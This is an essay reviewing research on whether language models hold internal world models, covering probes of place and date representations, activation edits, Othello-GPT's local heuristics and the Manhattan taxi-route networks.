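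Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested places worldwide and historical figures, representing each name by the average of its word vectors, with no network to process it. Probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. One mundane clue was that names of places farther east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising".

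An average of word vectors cannot distinguish London in England from London in Ontario, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles. Each article's vector is built from the words around links to it and from the articles it links with. The table compares the methods on names that have such a vector. "Order within countries" is the correlation between true and predicted positions after subtracting each country's average, so a method that gets only the country right scores zero.

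| | R², latitude / longitude | Typical error | Order within countries, latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors nearly match Llama-2 on dates, but on places Llama-2's typical error is less than a third of theirs. Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison also favours the article vectors in two ways. Each vector is already matched to the right place or person, while Llama-2 has to identify it from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, as do the place names.

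Barenholtz's more damaging result is that always guessing the average position of a place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama-2. Knowing only the century in which a person died gives an R² of almost exactly 1. So sorting names into countries and centuries would be enough to produce the high scores that made Gurnee and Tegmark's study famous, and word associations work well for that kind of sorting.

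Barenholtz concludes that no method orders places well within a country, but his appendix makes this less certain. When he removed the part of Llama-2's activations that depends linearly on the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose from 0.35 and 0.23 to 0.55 and 0.53. The activations therefore contain more local geography than a single worldwide probe detects. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes trained only on the United States reached 0.80 in the same model. That figure might again come from sorting places, this time into states, and Barenholtz did not test word vectors on those places.

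He also held out whole continents, and every method, including Llama-2, then did worse than always guessing the average position. This may reflect the limits of linear probes rather than the lack of a map. If the model encodes position in waves, as Karkada and colleagues describe, a linear probe fitted to the other continents could be badly wrong on the missing one even if the model's map were perfect. The dates give a fairer comparison because some missing periods have training data on both sides. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, the typical error was 97 years for Llama-2 and 183 years for averaged word vectors.

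Li, Viégas and Wattenberg said in 2025 that more work was needed to show that Gurnee and Tegmark's map was "learned", by which they meant that no equally simple function could read it from the input. Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's own input vectors for the tokens of a name, before any layer had processed them, and got scores of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. By the 24th layer, both scores were 0.88. The layers evidently add a good deal, mainly by placing names in the right country, but more than half of the final score was already available from the input vectors, which training had also shaped.

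### Moving cities and changing dates

Word vectors can show only what a probe could read without a language model. Marcus asked whether the model uses what the probe reads, and answering that requires an intervention. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tried one in *More than Correlation*, two months after his reply, on two older and smaller models.

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-Neo prompts of the form "[city] is located in the country of" and adjusted the activations at the city's name. Pushing the activations so that a probe placed the city farther from its true location lowered the model's accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero. Pushing them the other way raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already doing about as well as it could. Alternatively, a large enough push in almost any direction may ruin the answer. Random changes had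 no effect in a related test, which counts against this explanation, but the researchers describe no such check for this next-word test.

In a more specific edit, Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo to Buenos Aires in the model's internal representation. They had trained a separate classifier to name the country from the model's last layer. After the edit, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as expected if the model uses a map, but not by enough to change its answer. Williams adds that they tested only whether the results matched real geography, not whether they matched the word statistics.

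The evidence for dates is better. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, used Gurnee and Tegmark's songs, films and books and the same 7B model. Instead of a straight line, Modell fitted a curve through the activations, which gives a vector φ(*z*) for each year *z*. Adding a multiple of that vector to the activations at the end of a title,

*x′ = x + αφ(z)*

should shift the model's answer about the release date towards year *z*. Modell tried this on 1,400 works, with every target year from 1950 to 2020, and counted an answer as correct if it fell within two years of the target. The edits worked best at layers 8 and 14, depending on the decade of the work, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. Success was partial and varied with the target year. Still, the model usually went on giving a sensible year, so the edits weren't simply breaking it. Modell fitted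 a similar surface to places in the United States but did not try to move any of them.

This answers Marcus's objection in one narrow sense, because the information the probe detects affects the model's answers about dates. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result from a different method. It identifies attention heads that matter for facts tied to a particular year. Disabling these heads damaged the model's recall of such facts but left its general abilities intact.

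Other experiments show how easily one can overread such edits. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports a small set of directions that determines whether the model OLMo2-7B uses the past or future tense for a given current year. Copying the values from one prompt to another switched the tense. But in the early layers the swap worked more than 90% of the time even when the values came from a four-digit number that wasn't a date. What looked like a position on a timeline was, at least there, closer to "a number that looks like a year". For distances, *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) has only preliminary results. It swapped activations between prompts that said "near" a place and prompts that gave a number of miles, and the main effect seemed to come from disrupting the number. (*Linear Spatial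 World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) steered relations such as "above", but between objects described in the prompt, which is a different ability.)

### Is extracting the map the same as learning it?

Those who side with Sutskever can accept all the numbers in Barenholtz's study but disagree about what they imply. They think that learning a world model means recovering the world from its traces in text. Newspapers mention Seattle and San Diego together partly because the two cities are close. A system that turns counts of such mentions into a layout has recovered one of their causes, and it seems odd to dismiss the result because it came from counts.

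Karkada and colleagues' work supports this reply, although they present their result as one about statistics. In their mathematical account of the seasons, the time of year affects how often many words occur, and the vectors recover that hidden variable. On this account, "surface statistics" and "a representation of what produced the text" both describe the same vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark had treated the two as rival hypotheses and claimed evidence for the second.

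But if recovering a layout is enough for a world model, then a file of word vectors from the early 2010s has a world model of geography, even though it computes nothing when given a name. Some people may accept that. The claim about Llama-2 would then be true but much less interesting, and it would not show whether the model can reason with the map. The Othello result is stronger in this respect, because a fixed vector for each square could not supply the colours of the discs.

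### A test that would separate the readings

Barenholtz suggests testing places whose real position differs from what their names and the words that usually appear near them would suggest. In the four-city example, if Seattle and Houston became rivals in some industry, their joint mentions might rise from 20 to 80. The halving rule would then put them 3 units apart instead of 5, although neither city has moved. A system that has only associations should start to treat them as neighbours, while one with a map should keep them at opposite corners. Because indirect associations can preserve a layout, as they did for the months, the experimenter would have to compare the language model with word vectors trained on the same text.

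That would show whether the representation follows geography or word use. To show that the model uses it as a map, researchers could combine the comparison with Davis's question. They could move a town's representation several hundred kilometres, without changing the prompt, and ask the model for the town's distance from cities that texts rarely mention alongside it, for the direction of travel, and for which of two other towns is nearer. If the model uses a map, the answers should all shift to fit the new position. If it has only associations, the edit might change the name of the country or region but leave the distances as they were, or change them inconsistently. For dates, researchers could move a film from 1975 to 1995 and ask whether it came out before another film, or how old its director was at the time. Chen and colleagues asked only for the country and Modell only for the year,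 so neither experiment could distinguish a map from a well-organised set of labels.

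## Whether a collection of local rules counts as a world model

Nobody has yet shown that a language model uses its record of places as a map. The evidence for Othello-GPT is stronger, because editing one disc in its activations makes it predict moves that fit the edited board. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and got nearly perfect results from simple edits along their directions. But these experiments start from a board the network has already computed, so they don't show how it computes that board from a list of moves.

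To work out the board from a list of moves, a person would set out the four starting discs and replay the game, applying the same rule about trapped discs at every move. In mid-2024, students in a training programme created by Neel Nanda investigated how Othello-GPT does it. Their best guess was that it uses many independent rules, each covering a few squares. They called this a bag of heuristics, though they could not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm.

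### One neuron's rule on a board

Nanda's probes supply directions in the residual stream for the state of each square. The students used them to find neurons that push a square towards "mine" or "yours", then worked out when those neurons fire. One neuron in the second layer follows this rule:

*If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 hold discs, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".*

"Yours" refers to the opponent of the player about to move, so the rule assigns all three discs to whoever has just played A4. A neuron in the first layer blocks the rule when B4 is empty. If the token B4 appears earlier in the game, attention heads detect it and suppress that neuron.

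Suppose Black plays A4 when B4 and C4 are white and D4 is black. The move traps the two white discs and turns them over. A4, B4 and C4 are now black and White moves next, so the rule is correct for all three squares.

Now suppose B4 is white, C4 black and D4 white. Black traps only B4 by playing A4. D4 stays white, but the rule still marks it as Black's, because the rule depends only on whether B4 and C4 hold discs, not on their colours. Other rules have to correct the mistake. In the table below, only the A4 rule comes from the study. The other two rules and all the numbers are invented. Positive numbers push a square towards "yours" (black) and negative ones towards "mine" (white).

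| Rule | B4 | C4 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black has just played A4; B4 and C4 hold discs | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| White played D3 one move earlier; D4 and D5 held discs | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| White played C5 three moves earlier; C4 and C3 held discs | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **+2** | **+1** | **−1** |
| True state | yours | yours | mine |

The A4 rule is wrong about D4. The C5 rule is out of date, because Black has since retaken C4. The totals are still right for all three squares.

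The students saw signs of this kind of correction in the real network. When the A4 rule misfired, the network still reached the right answer but needed more layers to do so. The probes' readings of a square also tended to rise and fall over the first five layers before settling.

### From the board to a move

The students also found local rules in how the model chooses moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square. They found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns making one particular move legal. These neurons scored above 0.99 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Switching off pattern neurons in the middle and later layers lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves.

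Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on the 2024 study, automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions at most four deep, such as whether E2 is "mine". The trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer well (R² above 0.7). The network's moves stayed accurate when the researchers replaced the well-predicted neurons with their trees, but became much less accurate when they removed those neurons.

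A more specific test used two patterns that make the same move legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern. The move's probability fell by 0.057 in positions where that pattern made it legal and by 0.031 where the other pattern did. So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe, but they overlap with other mechanisms. The network's overall accuracy after the edit was still 99.4%. Singh and colleagues also cite Jim Maar's work on circuits that pass on changes of ownership between moves, which don't fit the local-rule account.

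The study also gives some support to the claim that the network represents the board. Many of the late-layer rules are about the contents of squares, and trees that used the network's internal board worked about as well as trees given the true one, as one would expect if the late layers used a stored board. To check whether the network stores extra copies, Singh and colleagues deleted the directions used by a linear probe that read the board with 99.4% accuracy. A new probe trained on what remained was only 33% accurate, which is chance for three options. As far as linear probes can detect, Othello-GPT stores the board once, however many rules contribute to it.

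### Ptolemy's circles

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell argues that if the students are right, Othello-GPT's representation is more like Ptolemy's model of the planets than a modern orrery. In that second-century model, each planet moved on a small circle (an epicycle) whose centre travelled around a larger one. It predicted positions fairly well but needed separate adjustments for each planet. Mitchell thinks a bag of heuristics is similarly accurate but not abstract or easy to use.

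Her 10×10 board example is an unfair test because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares. But the local rules strengthen her underlying point. If someone added the tokens, a network with one rule for trapping discs could apply it to the new squares as soon as it learned where they were, while a network whose rules are specific to particular squares would have to learn new ones for every line that crosses the added area.

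The comparison with Ptolemy also helps the other side, because Ptolemy did have a model of the sky. Astronomers could use it to calculate where Mars would be on a date that no table listed. Historians call it a poor model because it was complex and wrong about what moves around what. By the same reasoning, Othello-GPT would have a world model, though a clumsy one.

Ease of use also depends on the part of the network. The network needs many rules to compute the board, but later layers can then read a square from it with only a weighted sum. Mitchell also thinks that people probably mix heuristics with abstract models.

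### Could the network have done it any other way?

Readers of the students' report raised a different objection, that a transformer may be unable to follow the procedure a person would use. Replaying a game can take 60 steps in sequence, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It also can't update the finished board from the previous move, because a layer working on the board after move 20 can use only what lower layers produced for earlier moves, and those layers had not finished their boards. The network therefore has to combine partial results, and rules that are usually right may be close to the best this design allows.

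An ordinary computer program for finding legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks. We still say it follows an algorithm, because a few lines of code generate all the checks. The same could be true of the network if its rules for different squares followed one scheme. The students report that the A4 neuron's rule does not carry over to other parts of the board, but other neurons might do the equivalent job there. One could test this by comparing the rules for mirror-image squares. Closer matches would allow a shorter description of all the rules.

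Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for a mixture of a world model and heuristics, and they give Othello-GPT as an example that uses "a variety of brittle heuristics in its predictions". They meant shortcuts that work alongside the model's representation of the board. The students go further and claim that rules of this kind also compute that representation.

Their definition can also accommodate this. The state must be simple to read from the activations, but the part of the network that computes those activations can be arbitrarily complicated.

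### Seven models that agree

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) claim considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier studies. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello games and measured how often the models predicted an illegal move. They also had the models predict two moves in a row. The table gives the range of error rates across the seven models on random games, without earlier training on language.

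| Training games | One move | Two moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35.6–73.6% | 71.2–88.2% |
| 20,000 | 23.7–37.8% | 63.1–77.1% |
| 200,000 | 13.6–21.2% | 43.6–48.6% |
| 2 million | 7.7–16.3% | 26.4–36.3% |
| All (about 24 million) | under 0.1% | 2.8–5.5% |

Earlier training on language often made the models worse at Othello, especially when they had few games to learn from. The error rate on two moves is surprisingly high, since a model that almost never makes an illegal move should be able to make two legal ones. Yuan and Søgaard attribute the higher error rate to the difficulty of thinking ahead.

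Their main result is up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding". They mean that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board without examples that link moves to a picture of the board. The name comes from methods for translating between languages without a dictionary. A program searches for a linear map that makes one model's activations indistinguishable from another's, then refines the map using the pairs that match best. If both models represent the game with the same structure, the map should align their activations.

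Yuan and Søgaard's alignment scores are less impressive than the headline suggests. They measure how well models agree with each other, not with a board, and the scores without paired examples range from 72.6% to 97.2%. The models had also trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models with that much training still made illegal moves at least 23% of the time, so close agreement between them can't show that they represented the board correctly. In some examples, the square whose representation was most similar to the predicted square's was right next to it, which suggests that the models had learned something about the layout.

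This evidence does not address the objection about local rules, because seven networks trained on the same data could all learn much the same bag of heuristics, and their activations would then align just as well. Yuan and Søgaard did not examine how any of the models compute the board state.

### Adding up without an algorithm

Othello has a limited number of patterns, so a large enough set of local rules can cover the whole game. Arithmetic has no such limit, but in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found a similar mechanism in four general-purpose language models, including two versions of Llama 3.

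"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" uses "226 − 68 =" as its running example. The researchers swapped activations between different arithmetic problems to find the parts of the network that affected the answer. In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, about 200 neurons per layer in the later half of the network were enough for most of its arithmetic performance. One of these neurons responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of those numbers. Others respond to patterns in the inputs, such as an even first number. No single neuron has to compute the answer, because several can narrow it down together. If, hypothetically, a second neuron favoured answers ending in 8 and a third favoured answers from 120 to 165, then 158 would be the only answer supported by all three.

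Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the important neurons as heuristics of this sort. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums to which that type applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The sums the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, contrary to the researchers' expectation that it failed where too few heuristics applied. On the sums it got wrong, those neurons gave slightly less support in total to the correct number.

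In another model, Pythia, the researchers tracked the heuristics through training. The rules built up gradually, and no general method replaced them, whereas the small network that learned modular addition ended up with a compact method. But the language models read each number up to a limit (1,000 in Llama 3) as a single token, so they could not carry digits as people do. Models that read one digit at a time might learn something different.

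Nikankin and colleagues say that heuristics would be enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game, but that no heuristic is likely to work for every sum. On that view, local rules are a more serious problem for claims about language models than for claims about Othello-GPT.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network's internal organisation matters even when its outputs are perfect. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns the pixel's colour, so one can display any neuron's output across all positions as an image.

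One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed target. The other had the same layout but learned to copy the finished skull by ordinary training. In the bred network, the left and right halves of the skull share computation from early on, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network forms no symmetrical picture until the final layer, and changing its weights distorts the skull in meaningless ways.

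Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because the pieces interfere with things that should be independent. They compare it to code in which someone has pasted slightly different versions of the same function into many files. They worry that such a network will generalise badly where data are scarce and will have to learn the same regularity separately in each piece.

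Kumar and colleagues have much weaker evidence from language models. GPT-3, asked to total 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it wrongly answered 10 each time. This suggests that its counting depended on what it was counting. Newer models rarely make such mistakes, but Kumar and colleagues point out that the skull network makes no mistakes either, so correct answers would not show that the newer models' representations are no longer fractured. That is true, but it also means that only internal evidence could support their hypothesis about current models.

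Kumar and colleagues tried other ways of viewing the skull networks and still found the difference, which counts against the objection that the trained network looks disorganised only because of how they viewed it. The choice of view did matter for Othello-GPT, whose board looked disorganised under linear probes until Nanda changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours". The combined evidence suggests that Othello-GPT keeps a single record of the board, but its rules for how discs become trapped seem to be stored in many separate pieces.

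### A correct state or a short algorithm

Much of the disagreement is about whether that single record is enough. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) thinks it is enough for a modest kind of understanding, because the activations track the board, the network uses them to predict moves, and this can't be mere memorisation. But Freeborn thinks deep learning usually falls short of the scientific ideal, in which a few principles explain many cases. Evidence for one part of a unified theory supports the others, whereas in a patchwork of local rules, learning that the rule for A4 works gives no reason to trust a rule for H7.

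In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) say a model has "state-of-the-world understanding" if it tracks facts and how they change, and "principled understanding" if it has found a compact circuit that connects those facts. If the students are right, Othello-GPT has only the first.

This matters for Sutskever's argument that good prediction favours short descriptions of whatever produced the data. Othello-GPT recovered the board, as the argument implies it should. But the rules of Othello fit on a page, and the network apparently did not learn that short description, despite 20 million games and almost perfect predictions. Freeborn suggests that this is because training finds patchwork solutions easily, and once the error is low, there is little pressure on the network to reorganise. The modular-addition network did reorganise, but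 its training included a penalty on large weights, and the problem had a simple solution that the network could learn.

Networks can also learn more than pattern-matching when the task rewards it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network behind the chess engine Leela represents the best future moves internally and depends on these representations in some positions. Leela is not a language model, and it receives the board as input, so the finding provides little evidence about what networks learn from predicting text.

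Someone who wants to read or edit what a network represents needs only a correct state, however the network computes it. Whether the network uses a short algorithm matters more for predicting how it will perform when the rules change. Researchers could test this by training Othello-GPT further on positions where diagonal lines no longer trap discs, using only the left half of the board. A network with one general rule for diagonals should then apply the change on the right half too, while a network with a separate rule for each pattern should continue to treat discs there as trapped.

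## Whether navigation failures show that the internal map is missing

The mistakes of a network trained on taxi rides through Manhattan became a standard argument against world models. Othello-GPT almost never makes an illegal move, so its critics have had to question how it gets its answers. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew the street map implied by the taxi network's routes, and many of its streets were impossible. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same network's activations and found a nearly complete map of Manhattan.

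### A city as a finite automaton

A finite automaton is a fixed set of states, with rules for which tokens are legal in each state and which state each token leads to. Vafa and colleagues built one from a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. At most one street leaves each intersection in each of eight compass directions. A taxi ride is an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as "N NW NE", followed by an end token that is legal only at the destination. The legal next tokens depend on both the taxi's current intersection and its destination, so the automaton has 4,580² states, plus one for a finished ride, or about 21 million.

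The networks never saw the map. Vafa and colleagues trained them from scratch on three kinds of ride.

| Training set | How the researchers made the routes | Rides | Tokens | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | Shortest path for each real taxi trip | 2.9 million | 120 million | 12 layers |
| Noisy shortest routes | The same trips with artificial traffic | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 48 layers |
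| Random walks | Random legal turns from a random start | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 48 layers |

All three networks did well on the usual tests. They produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new origin-destination pairs, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Nearly every predicted move was legal. A linear probe on the last layer correctly identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

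### What legal moves can hide

Vafa and colleagues define a network as recovering the automaton if, from every state, it gives more than negligible probability to all the legal continuations and to no others. They prove that a network meets this definition if it predicts legal next moves perfectly, but nearly perfect prediction does not guarantee it.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses the example of a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet on a grid with 1,000 rows its choice is legal in more than 99% of states.

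Telling two boards apart can require looking more than one move ahead. On a grid with six rows, suppose column 1 holds two discs on one board and three on the other. The next three discs can go in that column on both boards, but a fourth fits only on the first. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, guarantees that any two states that really differ have some continuation that is legal from only one of them. A test of single moves will miss that continuation unless it is one move long.

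### Two tests in a small town

Vafa and colleagues turned this into two tests, which are easier to follow with an invented town as an example. The town has six intersections, with A, B and C from west to east along the top and D, E and F below them. Every street is one-way.

| Intersection | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| A | East to B, south to D |
| B | East to C, south to E |
| C | None |
| D | East to E |
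| E | East to F |
| F | North to C |

The compression test compares two routes to the same place. For a taxi going from A to C, "east, south" and "south, east" both lead to E, where the only legal way to finish is "east, north, end". A network accepts a continuation if it gives each token a probability above 1%. Suppose that after the first route and a move east, the network gives "north" a probability of 90%, but after the second route and the same move it gives only 0.4%. The network fails the test because it accepts the continuation after the first route but rejects it after the second, though both routes lead to the same corner.

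The distinction test compares routes that end in different places. After "east" the taxi is at B, and after "south" it is at D. A move east is legal from both, so the shortest continuations that are legal from B but not from D are "south" and "east, end". Recall is the share of these that the network accepts at B and rejects at D. Precision is the share of the continuations the network accepts at B and rejects at D that are in fact legal only from B. If the network separates B from D by "south" and "east, south", its precision is 0.5 because "east, south" is illegal from both. Its recall is also 0.5 because it misses "east, end".

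Manhattan has too many possible continuations to list, so to test compression on a pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations after one route and checked them after the other. The pair fails if even one token's probability falls below the threshold.

| Training data | Legal next move | Probe for position | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
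| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network almost always distinguishes different places, but it passes the compression test only half the time. It scores 100% on compression when the test covers only the next move, so its failures appear only over longer continuations.

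The scores also depend on the 1% threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it to 0.01%, the random-walk network scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on precision and 0.97 on recall. At 0.0001%, compression rose to 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11, because a network that accepts nearly everything can't distinguish between places. They conclude that every network is incoherent at every threshold. This seems right for the two networks trained on shortest routes, whose recall never exceeded 0.34, but it is a harsh description of the random-walk network at the 0.01% threshold.

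The definition also disadvantages the shortest-route networks, because their training rides contain few roundabout moves. A network that imitated those rides perfectly would give many legal moves almost no probability, so it would fail to "recover" the automaton even if it had the whole map.

### The same tests on Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two original Othello networks. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27.

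They then replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones. The random-games network still produced legal games at least 96% of the time, even when they replaced half its moves. The championship network's rate fell from 100% to 66% when they replaced 1% of its moves at random, and to 5% when they replaced 10%.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues had ranked the two networks in the same order by probing their activations for the board, so the behavioural and activation tests agree. If Othello-GPT does compute its board with a bag of local heuristics, those heuristics are good enough to treat different move sequences alike when they lead to the same position, so passing the compression test doesn't require a short general algorithm.

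### The map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues visualized the taxi result by having each network generate routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections and trying to fit the routes onto a single map. Their algorithm used real streets where possible and added a made-up one only when a route required it. It allowed at most four streets out of an intersection and none longer than half a mile. The random-walk network's map still had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers crossing other streets.

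Occasional random mistakes in writing out routes from a correct map could not explain the tangled map that the network's routes produced. Vafa and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct routes with random mislabelled moves, in the same proportion of routes as the network got wrong. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The detour test measures whether any of this affects navigation in practice. At each move, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with another legal move that still left a way to reach the destination in time. The table shows how often the ride was still valid.

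| Probability of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes, random detours | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest routes, random detours | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks, random detours | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks, network's least favoured legal move | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

Public accounts blurred these differences. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. That figure fits the networks trained on shortest routes, but the random-walk network, whose tangled map illustrates the paper, lost little accuracy until detours made up half its moves. The experiment also forced the taxi off its route rather than closing any streets.

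Later accounts also stated the conclusion more strongly. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa says that the AI is "essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn". Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, write that such models often fail to encode the street network's global structure in their latent states (their activations). The 2024 tests could not establish that, because the compression, distinction, map-drawing and detour tests all measure outputs. Vafa and colleagues' only test of activations was the probe, which found the taxi's position.

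### Inside the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues worked on the released random-walk network. For each intersection *v*, they averaged the residual-stream vectors from rides passing through it (*c_v*) and subtracted the overall average (*c̄*):

*u_v = c_v − c̄*

Averaging the activations for each intersection gives it a direction without training a probe. The method then locates the taxi in a new ride by finding the intersection whose average is closest to the current activations. At layer 18, it correctly identified 99.6% of intersections on at least 90% of visits.

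They then moved the taxi inside the network. Suppose the destination is one block north of intersection X and one block west of intersection T. The taxi is at X, so the network should predict "north". Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations at layer 11,

*h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X*

and checked whether the prediction changed to "west". In a sample of 200 such cases it changed correctly 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random intersections and never without an edit. Across all the suitable cases, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections tested. So the network uses this record of position when it chooses a move.

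A list of intersections is not yet a map, which also needs the streets between them. Beckmann and colleagues tested for streets in two ways:

- In the steering test, they added an intersection's direction to the activations, gave the network a move, and looked at which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%.
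- In the probing test, they trained one linear probe per compass direction to predict the next intersection from the activations during ordinary rides. The probes were right 89.2% of the time for starting intersections left out of their training.

The probing result is less conclusive than it looks because the directions also encode latitude and longitude very accurately (R² of 0.988, against about 0.5 in an untrained network). A probe for "east" might learn to shift any position one block east and land on the right corner, even if the network did not represent the street. The steering test avoids this problem because it trains nothing, but it gives odd results in a smaller random-walk network. There, the correct intersection made the top five for only 39.7% of streets, though the probes did nearly as well as in the large network. Beckmann and colleagues treat success on the steering test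 as good evidence that the network represents streets, and failure as inconclusive. That seems reasonable, but it leaves the evidence for streets weaker than the evidence for intersections.

They also tested Vafa's remark about rebuilding the map at every turn. When they erased the position information stored at earlier points in rides of 27 to 34 moves, their accuracy in reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping the last six positions brought accuracy back to 91.7%. Erasing the information about past moves instead left accuracy at 99.0%. So the network updates a running record of where the taxi is rather than working it out afresh from the list of moves.

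To get a taxi to its destination, the network needs the destination's direction as well as the legal moves. It represents that direction in what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a two-dimensional plane in its activations where the angle gives the direction. When they set the angle, the taxi headed that way, with a median error of 18°. When they removed the plane, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the taxi's success rate for destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. The network can therefore fail to reach a destination for reasons unrelated to its map.

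### Why the position signal fails

The network stores directions for 4,516 intersections in a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide, and 90% of their variation fits into 244 dimensions. The directions therefore have to overlap, which is called superposition and which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied in small artificial networks. The angle between an intersection's direction and the closest other direction averages about 48°.

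The overlap makes errors possible. If the signal for the true intersection has strength *s*, a neighbour at angle *θ* picks up a signal of *s* cos *θ* without the taxi being anywhere near it. The true intersection is then ahead by only

*s − s cos θ = s(1 − cos θ)*

At 48°, the lead is about a third of *s*. Healthy rides typically have a signal of 430, which gives a lead of about 142, well above the usual background noise of about 50. In the worst group of failures, the median signal just before the illegal move was 171, which gives a lead of only 57, so ordinary noise can make the wrong intersection the strongest.

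The signal weakens in situations that were almost absent from the training data. A random walk often ends near where it started, so training rides typically began nine moves from their destination, while the pairs used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart. In ordinary rides, only 0.1% of positions had at least 60 moves behind them and at least 20 still to go. In Beckmann and colleagues' version of the test, 5.4% of positions did, and these produced 57% of the illegal moves.

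Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves by the state of the position signal. In 29% of cases the signal had largely broken down. In 25%, the signal for a partly similar intersection was stronger than the signal for the true one. In 24%, the true intersection's signal was still strongest, but others contributed enough to promote an illegal move. Another 16% occurred deep into rides, when a feature that favours giving up had become active and the position signal was noisy. Removing the noise while keeping the true signal cut the probability of an illegal move by between 63% and 90%, depending on the group. This intervention provides much better evidence than a correlation between weak signals and errors would.

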